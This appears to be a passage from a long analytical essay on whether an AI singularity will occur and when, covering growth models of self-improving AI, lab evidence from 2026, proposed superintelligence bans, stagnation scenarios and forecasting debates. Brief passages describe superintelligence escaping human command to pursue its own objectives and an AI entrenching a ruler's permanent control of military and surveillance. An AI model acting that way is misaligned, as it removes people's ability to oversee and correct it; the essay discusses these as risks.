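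Economists have a general version of this reply. In a forum discussion of Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, one commenter cited Erdil and Besiroglu (2023). They show that standard growth models can produce hyperbolic growth despite strongly diminishing returns to research, if AI can replace people in most economically useful tasks and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that his paper had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, since anyone can overcome them by assuming faster growth elsewhere. He wants a strong argument that the growth will be fast enough.

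Bottlenecks could also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast and the last tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. For example, Google's AI system AlphaEvolve sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini, the company's main AI model, by 23%, but training time fell by only about 1%, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. Those figures imply that the calculation took up roughly a twentieth of training time, so doing it instantly would have saved only about 5%.

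Commenters on Harris's summary replied that intelligent researchers work around bottlenecks. A lab that runs short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. The argument holds for many shortages, and researchers have the most reason to improve the slowest part of a process next. It is less convincing for work that takes time in the physical world, such as building a chip factory, however good the plan.

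Thorstad's remaining argument is that growth in computing power need not mean equal growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs.

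Forethought accepts much the same relationship. It estimates that each jump as large as the one from the language model GPT-3 to GPT-4 has required about a thousand times more effective compute. The factor of 10¹² available from software would amount to four more such jumps. If A in the model is effective compute, and intelligence rises by an equal step each time A is multiplied by a thousand, then exponential growth in A brings only steady progress in intelligence. An intelligence explosion, which requires a − b to be above zero, could still happen, but it would raise intelligence by less than the factor of 10¹² suggests, and nobody knows whether four jumps beyond human level would be enough to reach superintelligence.

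Together, these doubts are strong reasons not to expect a leap to superintelligence in 18 months on the basis of a general argument. They have much less force against Chalmers, who allowed decades. The estimates of returns that Forethought collected are the kind of evidence Thorstad asked for, but a central value of 1.2 in a range from 0.4 to 3.6 does not settle the question either way.

### Extrapolating from history

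Robin Hanson agreed with Chalmers's conclusion but thought his argument was unnecessarily complicated. Humanity's capacities have long been growing at an increasing rate. By Hanson's figures, the number of human foragers doubled about every hundred thousand years, the farming population about every thousand, and the industrial economy about every fifteen. If another era sped up growth by as much as farming and industry did, the economy would double every few months or less. If each era contains a similar number of doublings, the next era should start within a century or so.

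Even without a new era, Hanson expected superintelligence within a few centuries. He was judging the ability of civilisation as a whole, including its machines and institutions, because that is what cures diseases and ends poverty. For many mental tasks, our civilisation is already as far beyond people of a hundred thousand years ago as they were beyond mice. Individuals have improved too, with average IQ scores in rich countries rising by about three points a decade for roughly a century.

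This makes the eventual arrival of something superintelligent seem fairly ordinary, but it gives little support to the singularity defined earlier, which depends on AI that improves AI. A civilisation could meet Hanson's standard through better schools, bigger research institutes and faster computers, with people in charge of design throughout. The prediction of a new era also rests on only two earlier changes in the speed of growth, and it assumes that growth will continue, which an enquiry into collapse cannot take for granted.

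Kurzweil also extrapolated, but from technology instead of the whole economy. His law of accelerating returns holds that technological progress is exponential. He plotted computing, communications and biotechnology, found that performance in each typically doubled every couple of years, and projected these trends forward to a singularity around 2045. Bostrom notes that this version is more gradual than Vinge's, with progress accelerating steadily across many technologies and no sudden takeover by self-improving machines.

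Bostrom made three criticisms of Kurzweil's argument. First, the trends might not continue for another four decades. Second, Kurzweil had picked fast-moving fields, while many other technologies improve slowly. Economic growth is a fairer overall index because it weights each innovation by how much it matters, and the world economy takes about 20 years to double. Over forty years, doubling every two years gives a factor of about a million, while growth at the economy's pace gives a factor of four. Third, if progress has always been exponential, it must be vastly faster now than in the distant past, which is far from obvious. The historian of technology Vaclav Smil, for example, considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history.

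The criticism about hand-picked fields is the most damaging to Kurzweil's date, but it has little bearing on the feedback loop. AI research could run away while the rest of the economy grew at its usual pace, at least until the research needed more factories and power stations than that economy could supply.

### The evidence from 2026

By 2026 AI was doing enough AI research for people to check directly whether it was speeding that research up. In October Google DeepMind published a safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). According to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the laboratory had found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but about 88% of code changes needed human work. People still chose research directions, designed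 experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

The finding rested largely on a survey of 12 senior staff. Google DeepMind also tracked its models on an index built from 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no acceleration or a fairly important one. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

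About six weeks later, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' capabilities, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), from unwire.hk, pointed out that he gave no figure for the size of the effect. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because Google had released several more models in between. But the November statement deserves less weight, because the October finding came with numbers and the November one came from an executive describing the company's own products amid fierce commercial competition.

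In November, OpenAI published a longer record, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which tracks how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. On OpenAI's plot of these scores, progress accelerates steeply in 2026.

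That is a striking change, though it looks larger because earlier progress was so slow. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. The researcher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought an avalanche of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027, by analogy with recent advances in mathematics. But pretraining research needs far more experiments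 than mathematical proofs do, and large ones take months.

A direct test of AI agents as researchers produced only small gains. Volunteers in a public project compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The research organisation METR had six AI models try to improve an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR's very uncertain estimate is that human improvements had cost roughly $2,500 per 1%, so $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%. The project's maintainer thought most of the AI ideas were usable but many were not very original. The Decoder noted that the newest generation of models could do better.

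All of this evidence comes from a period in which people and AI share the research. As AI takes over more of the work, progress should speed up at least once (a rise in k in the model), whatever the values of a and b. Changes of method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. Distinguishing a runaway loop from a single speed-up would require seeing whether progress keeps accelerating after AI does nearly all the research, and no laboratory has reached that point. In a 2026 statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, leading figures from the main Western laboratories wrote that companies "could be close to automating AI research", and that the resulting acceleration was hard to predict.

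The 2026 record makes it much more plausible that AI will do most AI research, but only slightly changes the estimate of what happens afterwards. The pretraining record shows that b has not yet become prohibitive, at least for a laboratory that keeps adding computing power.

### Would slow growth count?

If a is slightly smaller than b, with a − b at −0.2, AI still becomes a thousand times more capable in 21 years and a million times more capable in 106 years. Over those 106 years the growth rate falls from 0.7 a year to about 0.04, but A keeps rising until it reaches a physical limit. Diminishing returns of this kind delay superintelligence but don't prevent it.

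Writers differ over whether to call that a singularity. Thorstad would not, because he reserves the word for accelerating growth. Bostrom uses it only for the abrupt path to posthumanity. Chalmers applies it more broadly, allowing decades for each step. One commenter on Harris's summary proposed using the word only if the economy grows tenfold within ten years, or about 26% a year.

Under the definition used here, a singularity requires a rapid rise in AI capability, driven by AI that improves AI. Exponential growth at a constant rate would qualify if it took AI from human level to superintelligence in 20 years. If the same process took a century, it would be a borderline case, and if it took several thousand years, it would not count. In Forethought's gradual scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because factories take years to build, and only later reaches doubling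 times of months or less. People living through the first decade of that scenario might reasonably conclude that no singularity was happening.

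## Could a surviving civilisation stop short by choice or by stagnation?

Even slow AI research can eventually reach superintelligence if it continues. But a civilisation that avoided every disaster might still stop because people refused to go further, a world government froze technology, or a shrinking population ran out of researchers. Unlike Altman's claim, Chalmers's allows for a refusal or a ban.

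### What a permanent refusal would take

Bostrom considered whether humanity might "decide" not to develop technology beyond a certain level, either deliberately or because its institutions and attitudes happened to prevent it. He thought this unlikely because four conditions would have to hold. Enough people would have to turn against a process of innovation that looks almost unstoppable. They would have to impose the decision on every country and every underground group. The decision would have to last for tens of thousands of years. And whatever made this possible, such as worldwide mind control or total surveillance, could not itself transform the human condition.

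Bostrom had all advanced technology in mind. Giving up only superintelligence would be a much smaller sacrifice, because people could keep their medicines, robots and ordinary AI. It would also be harder to sustain, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and superintelligence would become cheaper to build every year.

### Cloning and biological weapons

Human reproductive cloning is the most encouraging precedent for stopping by choice. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. Technical difficulty is probably not the main obstacle, since a Chinese laboratory announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. The law also has gaps, since the United Nations declaration of 2005 is non-binding and the United States has no federal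 ban.

The restraint on human cloning has held mainly because hardly anyone wants a clone. Infertile couples have better options, most attempts to clone animals fail, and cloning people would give a country no advantage over others.

One person can easily break such a rule, as happened in a related field of research. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of human embryos that became twin girls, although most scientists in the field thought nobody should try this yet. A court jailed him for three years. The rule survived because the breach changed little outside the families involved, but a rule against superintelligence might not survive its first breach.

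Biological weapons are a more worrying case. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that bans them, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The convention has no inspectors. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat for over a decade.

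Even so, no government has openly used germs in war since signing the ban. Germs act slowly and unpredictably and can infect the attacker's own side, and the strongest powers already had nuclear weapons. The ban worked where the weapon was of little use, but it didn't prevent cheating when a government could hide it and suspected its rivals of doing the same.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that, in a decentralised world, it is extremely difficult to prevent the development of any technology for which there is market demand. Demand for AI is enormous, and it comes from armies as well as customers. But superintelligence, like germ weapons, might harm its owner, which is a reason for restraint.

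### Proposals for a pause or a ban

In October 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon were among those calling for a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They backed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has collected more than 71,000 signatures. The statement proposes a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. In the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed and only 5% supported the status quo, as thezvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. This shows that a ban would be popular, but not that voters would give anything up for it, because respondents only had to agree with a campaigner's sentence.

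Some of the people building the technology want to slow down too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to 'hit the brakes' on AI* (2026). Sanders replied that slowing down was not enough and asked for a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The campaigner Andrea Miotti, whose group ControlAI has circulated a draft bill in Congress, made a similar objection in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, arguing that a slower route to superintelligence does nothing to reduce the danger at the end of it. Miotti's distinction is important for timing because Amodei's proposal would only delay a singularity, while a ban that held would prevent one.

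That same month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Penalties would run to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The House version would also halt work on any AI system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had enough staff and had issued safety rules.

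Both versions were still in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and the day after the election Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, called for a pause and a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. But unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again. They would also need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto from Trump, who opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Britain, Miotti reports, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence at home and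 oblige the government to campaign for a worldwide ban. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law.

The United States and China are holding talks on AI, but not about stopping its development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

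Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An agreement to involve humans in military AI decisions does not limit how capable either country can make its AI.

### Could a ban hold?

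Whether governments would choose to stop depends largely on whether they expect the builder of a superintelligence to control it. If they do, each has a strong reason to build it whatever the others do, and Vinge was right that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. If they expect that nobody could control it, winning the race is no better than losing it, and every country has a selfish reason to stop. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* contrasts nuclear weapons, which remain tools under human command, with a superintelligent system, which would pursue its own objectives.

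In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt accepts that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage, but argues that no nation has an interest in losing control of its own military systems. He adds that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Conditional offers like this are useful only if each side can check that the others are complying.

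Governments could probably enforce a limit on AI training at present, because training a leading model takes huge data centres that are hard to hide. The House bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations relies on this, but better algorithms would make it less effective. If they cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁰ in about ten and a half years. A single good graphics card, at 10¹⁴ operations a second, could then train it in about twelve days. Superintelligence may need far more than 10²⁵ operations, but starting from a figure a thousand times higher adds only about six years. The bill would let officials adjust the threshold annually, and a ban on research into algorithms would slow the trend. In the long run, though, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers as well as data centres.

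Making a ban permanent is harder still. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years and a one in ten chance of lasting about 230. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, its yearly risk of failure would have to stay below about 1 in 14,000. No treaty or government has a record that would justify assuming a risk that low.

Bostrom's remaining obstacle is that the means of refusal must not transform humanity. This mattered to him because he was asking whether the human condition could stay roughly as it is, but it matters less to the question of whether a singularity happens. A civilisation that drugged and closely watched its people, and never built a superintelligence, would not meet his definition of a plateau, but it would still have avoided a singularity.

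### A government that freezes technology

Caplan's chapter describes how such a world might come about. Totalitarian governments have been short-lived, which he attributes largely to succession. The Soviet Union and Maoist China softened because new leaders no longer wanted to bear the burden of terror, not because it had stopped working. These leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could isolate itself, but then it would stop learning from its rivals, fall behind and eventually become easy to overthrow.

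A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its elite would have no better society to envy or competitor to fear, so the economy and science could stagnate safely. Stagnation might even help, since "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to apply than "avoid every change that might weaken us". A reader of Caplan's earlier post on Econlib (2005) suggested ancient Egypt as an example of how long a state can last without outside pressure.

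Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His figure drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. These numbers imply that he gave a single world state at most a one-in-five chance. He calls these estimates guesses, and he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect.

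The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours put the chance of lasting totalitarianism below 1% over roughly the next century. This is consistent with Caplan's 5%, which is half a per cent per century if spread evenly over ten centuries. 80,000 Hours points out that a regime would have to dominate much of the world, then defeat outside rivals and internal resistance and keep its own values from drifting. No oppressive regime has lasted unchanged for much more than a century.

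Another objection is that a world government could come too late to prevent a singularity. Caplan expected one to take a few centuries to emerge, which is too slow if a singularity is only decades away. In a 2006 paper, *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom had suggested a faster route, in which one country or bloc makes a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and uses it to subdue the rest. Caplan doubted that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough.

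A regime that did take over would also need new technology to stay in power. Caplan suggested brain scans to detect secret sceptics, genetic selection for obedience, and drugs that keep a dictator alive. 80,000 Hours thinks most, and possibly all, plausible routes to lasting power depend on advanced AI. The rulers would therefore have to develop AI far enough to secure their position but stop before it became superintelligent.

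Caplan also warned that fear of catastrophe could become the reason for creating a world government. The warning applies well to superintelligence, because enforcing a treaty that required the inspection of every computer on Earth would take many of the powers a world dictator would want. The more effective the enforcement system was, the more tempting it would be to seize control of it.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

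Technology could also stop without anyone deciding that it should. In most countries women now have fewer children than it takes to keep the population steady, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The economist Charles Jones worked out what a lasting decline would do to innovation in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). People produce ideas, and ideas raise living standards. In a simplified version of Jones's model,

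growth rate of A = k × N / A^b

Here A is the level of technology, which starts at 1, and N is the number of researchers as a fraction of today's. The constant k is the initial growth rate, and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find, as before. If N stays the same, progress slows but never ends. If N shrinks by a fraction n every year, A approaches a ceiling of (1 + bk/n)^(1/b).

If productivity initially grows by 1% a year, the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year, and b is 3, the ceiling is about 1.6, so living standards would rise by another 60% and then level off. That value of b is close to an estimate that Jones and three colleagues made for the American economy. A population of 8 billion shrinking by 1% a year would die out in about 2,300 years.

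A fast-moving field has much more room. Take one that starts out improving by 70% a year, with b at 1.

| Years from now | A with a steady number of researchers | A with 1% fewer each year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 | 19 |
| 100 | 71 | 45 |
| 300 | 211 | 68 |
| No limit | no ceiling | 71 |

Population decline is a serious obstacle to human-level AI only if AI still needs to improve a great deal. Over thirty years the decline hardly matters. But if human-level AI needed a thousandfold improvement, a steady workforce would achieve it after about 1,400 years, while a shrinking one never would.

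Robin Hanson has used similar reasoning to forecast an innovation pause that could last for centuries. In Hanson's account, the world economy shrinks along with its population, innovation nearly stops, and growth resumes only when small groups with large families, such as the Amish, have become a large part of humanity. The Amish number about 400,000 and double roughly every twenty years. At that pace they would need a little under three centuries to reach 8 billion. Most of them now leave school at about 14, so they would also have to take up science, and then keep having large families, which groups that modernise usually don't do.

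Drawing more people into research could postpone the pause. Only about one person in 900 works as a researcher, and each doubling of that share would make up for some 70 years of decline at 1% a year. Many talented people in poor countries never get the chance to do research.

The most important reply is that AI could replace the missing researchers. If machines do research, N depends on the supply of chips and electricity instead of births, and the ceiling disappears. Partial replacement would not remove it, because if a tenth of the work still needs people, those people remain the bottleneck. Chip factories need skilled workers too. Still, population decline is slow compared with AI research, and the United Nations projects that the population will not peak for about sixty years. Hanson's pause would prevent a singularity this century only if AI stalled well short of replacing researchers.

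### Delay or prevention

A twenty-year pause would delay a singularity by at most twenty years, and probably by less, because developers would resume with better chips unless the pause covered chip development too. An international ban with good inspection might last several decades. A world dictatorship or a long fall in population could delay a singularity by centuries or a few millennia.

Each of these obstacles would permanently prevent a singularity only if its annual chance of failing kept shrinking fast enough that it might never fail. Ordinary institutions do not behave like that, because leaders die and their successors want different things. Low birth rates don't either, because any group that keeps having children eventually outnumbers those that don't. Population decline would be final only if every group declined to extinction.

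80,000 Hours describes an arrangement that might last, in which a ruler could give an AI full control of the state's military, surveillance and cybersecurity resources, instruct it to pursue the same goals for ever, and use digital error correction to keep those goals from drifting. The AI would have to outwit every human opponent for thousands of years, so it would probably need to be superintelligent or close to it.

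## Without a collapse, is the wait measured in years, centuries or millennia?

If nobody bans superintelligence and civilisation stays intact, the wait depends on how much research is left to do. In a conversation recorded in 2009, Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, agreed that the research could succeed but disagreed about how long it would take. Yudkowsky expected people to build an AI that would improve itself into a superintelligence within one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable.

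Aaronson objected mainly to the words "not-too-distant future". He accepted almost everything else in the claim, and he knew of no law of physics that rules out machines as far beyond us as we are beyond ants.

### Why a few thousand years?

Aaronson estimated how far away a singularity is from how much progress researchers had made so far. In the 1960s, the story goes, researchers thought computer vision would make a good summer project for an undergraduate. Decades later they were still working on it, because they were trying to match the results of a billion years of evolution. Aaronson said the uncertainty in his estimate was "in the exponent", so the true figure might be hundreds of years or tens of thousands.

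He had set out a longer case in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a reply to Kurzweil, but much of it explains why he chose to work on other things. He argued that easier questions had to come first, that a very distant goal might turn out to be the wrong one, and that other clever people were already worrying about this question. He also cited the Doomsday argument, a statistical case for expecting humanity to end fairly soon. His evidence about the date was weaker. Progress in transport and energy seemed to him to have slowed, and his own AI research, which included programming a team of football-playing robots, had convinced him that the field was exciting but had a very long way to go. If forced to guess, he would say "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

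He compared the problem to P versus NP, a major open question in his own field, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers could state that question precisely but had no idea how far they were from an answer. This is a good reason to distrust any predicted date, including one several thousand years away.

Yudkowsky made that objection in a comment under the post. He wrote that Aaronson was confusing not knowing how to build AI with knowing that it was far off. He argued that people had thought aeroplanes and atomic energy were fifty years away or impossible, both when they were a century away and when they were five years away. In the 2009 conversation, he asked whether people 5,000 years from now might have moon-sized quantum computers and still lack human-level AI. Aaronson thought they might. Yudkowsky then suggested that AI felt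 very hard to Aaronson, so he had picked a number of years that sounded equally impressive. Aaronson said this was "basically correct".

Michael Vassar, another commenter on the 2008 post, could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia. But modern science is only about four centuries old, so no modern scientific project has had a thousand years to succeed.

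Robin Hanson agreed that hand-coded AI was hard and far off. But in his reply, Overcoming Bias' *Aaronson on Singularity*, he wrote that AI would likely arrive within about half a century by another route, whole brain emulation. He also thought that more study could substantially reduce people's ignorance of the subject, and that academics avoided it because it seemed silly.

Aaronson predicted how AI would arrive better than he predicted when. He expected a worldwide effort, with plenty of warning from a series of intermediate systems, such as AI at the level of an ant and then a frog. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had often used a fable in which nine people in a basement work out some mathematics and suddenly produce a superintelligence. Large companies have since released a series of increasingly capable intermediate systems to the public.

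### What Aaronson thinks now

Critics revived the recording in 2023. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson admitted that he should have taken more seriously the chance of AI transforming civilisation within a decade. In his own defence, he wrote that Yudkowsky had expected somebody to find a revolutionary key to AI, whereas the progress came from making neural networks bigger, which neither of them, and hardly any AI experts, had foreseen. Aaronson changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw the evidence, and later took a two-year position at OpenAI.

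He traced the mistake to placing the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He had thought of "It might take thousands of years" as an admission of ignorance, but had treated it as a forecast that nothing much would happen. Someone who is unsure whether it will take ten years or ten thousand has to take the possibility of ten years seriously.

In August 2026, Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that this was "pretty clearly the last year" of mathematics and theoretical computer science in their familiar style. Three months later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explained in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The next day, OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply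 two n × n matrices grows essentially as n^(9/4). Aaronson had never expected proving that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Recent AI results in mathematics are very hard to reconcile with the view that human-level AI is thousands of years away. Aaronson, who had once compared human-level AI to P versus NP, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt "not far". He said the week's events looked very much as he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity, though he hoped it would stay within mathematics. A singularity in the core sense hasn't started, because a machine that proves theorems is not yet designing its successor.

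### Forecasting from the time already spent

Yudkowsky also made an argument in 2009 that requires no knowledge of AI. He said that if Aaronson's uncertainty really was in the exponent, Aaronson should expect the remaining wait to be about as long as the wait so far. AI research began as a field at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, so that meant another fifty or sixty years.

The rule follows if the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the whole wait. Suppose t years have passed without success. More than m further years remain only if t is less than a fraction t/(t + m) of the total, and under this assumption

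chance of waiting more than m further years = t / (t + m)

The rule depends only on the ratio of m to t. In 2009 t was 53 years, so the median wait was another 53 years. The chance of waiting more than a century was 35%, more than 1,000 years 5%, and more than 5,000 years about 1%. By this rule, Aaronson's figure of a few thousand years was possible but very unlikely.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on AI risk, compared the wait for AI to tossing a coin. In a simple version, someone tosses the coin once a year, and heads means that AI arrives. The coin's bias is unknown, so the model treats every bias as equally likely at the start. After t tails in a row, the chance that the next m tosses are also tails is (t + 1)/(t + m + 1). For 53 tails and another 1,000 years, this is again about 5%. A wait of millennia comes out so unlikely because the model starts with a very optimistic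 50% chance that AI arrives in the first year.

Aaronson could have escaped Yudkowsky's conclusion by rejecting the assumption about the present. He said that he didn't literally mean a prior spread evenly over all exponents, which cannot exist because its probabilities would not add up to one. A ceiling on the wait solves that problem. Suppose AI was bound to arrive within 10,000 years of 1956, with every doubling of the wait equally likely. By 2009, people had learned only that the wait was longer than 53 years. The median remaining wait is then about 675 years, and the chance that it exceeds 1,000 years is 43%. With a ceiling of 1,000 years, the median falls to about 177. Yudkowsky's figure is much lower because his rule assumes that people are unlikely to be asking so early in a very long wait. What was known about AI in 2009 did not settle which assumption to use.

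The rule is also sensitive to the starting date.

| Start of the wait | Years elapsed by 2009 (also the median further wait) | Chance of more than 1,000 further years |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 53 | 5% |
| First electronic computers, about 1945 | 64 | 6% |
| Galileo's telescope, 1609 | 400 | 29% |
| First writing, about 3000 BC | about 5,000 | 83% |

The later starting dates make more sense, because nobody in ancient Sumer was trying to build an AI. But the same reasoning counts against 1956, when only a handful of people were trying. If research effort grew by 7% a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), half of all the work ever done on AI would have been done in the last ten years. If the rule applied to work instead of years, and effort kept growing at that pace, the median wait would also be ten years.

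The rule also leaves out progress, so it is useful mainly to people who have no other evidence. By 2026 t had risen to 70, so the median further wait was 70 years and the chance of waiting more than 1,000 years was 6.5%. The predicted wait had grown during the years in which AI improved fastest. Yudkowsky noted this problem in 2009, saying that if AI took another fifty years, the rule would still predict a century's wait two days before it arrived.

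### How earlier predictions turned out

Chalmers collected several earlier dates, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 | Right or nearly so, if Chen and colleagues are correct |
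| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but a surprise before 2040 | Too cautious, if Chen and colleagues are correct |

Yudkowsky based his date on trends in computer hardware and abandoned it long before it passed. His page with the prediction was already marked obsolete when Chalmers cited it. A thirty-year forecast by Vinge, quoted in Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, ran out in 2023. Hanson's fifty-year forecast for brain emulation has three decades left, but machine learning has overtaken that approach.

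The famous wrong forecasts before 2020 were too optimistic, while most of the later ones were too cautious. Misha Belkin, who later co-wrote the *Nature* article declaring that human-level AI had arrived, commented on Aaronson's 2023 post that learning theorists in 2010 thought such progress impossible with any method in sight. He wrote that radically new methods might have taken 100 years or even 1,000. Aaronson's guess was therefore not unusual among people who understood the mathematics of learning, but they underestimated how far existing methods could go.

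Even in December 2023, another commenter, Mark Srednicki, saw no sign that human-level AI was close. He wanted to see an AI find the elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, and noted that ChatGPT had not yet learned to multiply. Less than three years later, Anthropic's AI and one of the company's mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, a much deeper statement about the primes. Srednicki's test required the AI to start from elementary facts, so this proof doesn't quite meet it, but he clearly didn't expect such a result so soon.

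Kurzweil's predictions about human-level AI have held up well, although many of his critics had good arguments. Aaronson thought Kurzweil's dates were absurdly precise. The AI researcher Peter Norvig commented on the same post that some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed to rest on little more than a habit of extending exponential curves, but that Kurzweil had a better record than Norvig himself. A good record on human-level AI is not evidence for Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity, which also depends on what happens after AI reaches that level.

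### Surveys of AI researchers

Large surveys give a fairer picture of what researchers expect than famous individual forecasters, who are known partly for their striking dates. Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Katja Grace surveyed leading AI scientists in 2016, and 352 replied. Their combined answers, which Grace and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), gave an even chance that by about 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

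That date changed only slightly in their second large survey, but much more in the third, in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than respondents had said the year before.

Answers to these surveys depended heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date by which respondents gave it an even chance moved from 2047 to 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. The 69-year gap is about as large as the waits the surveys are supposed to measure.

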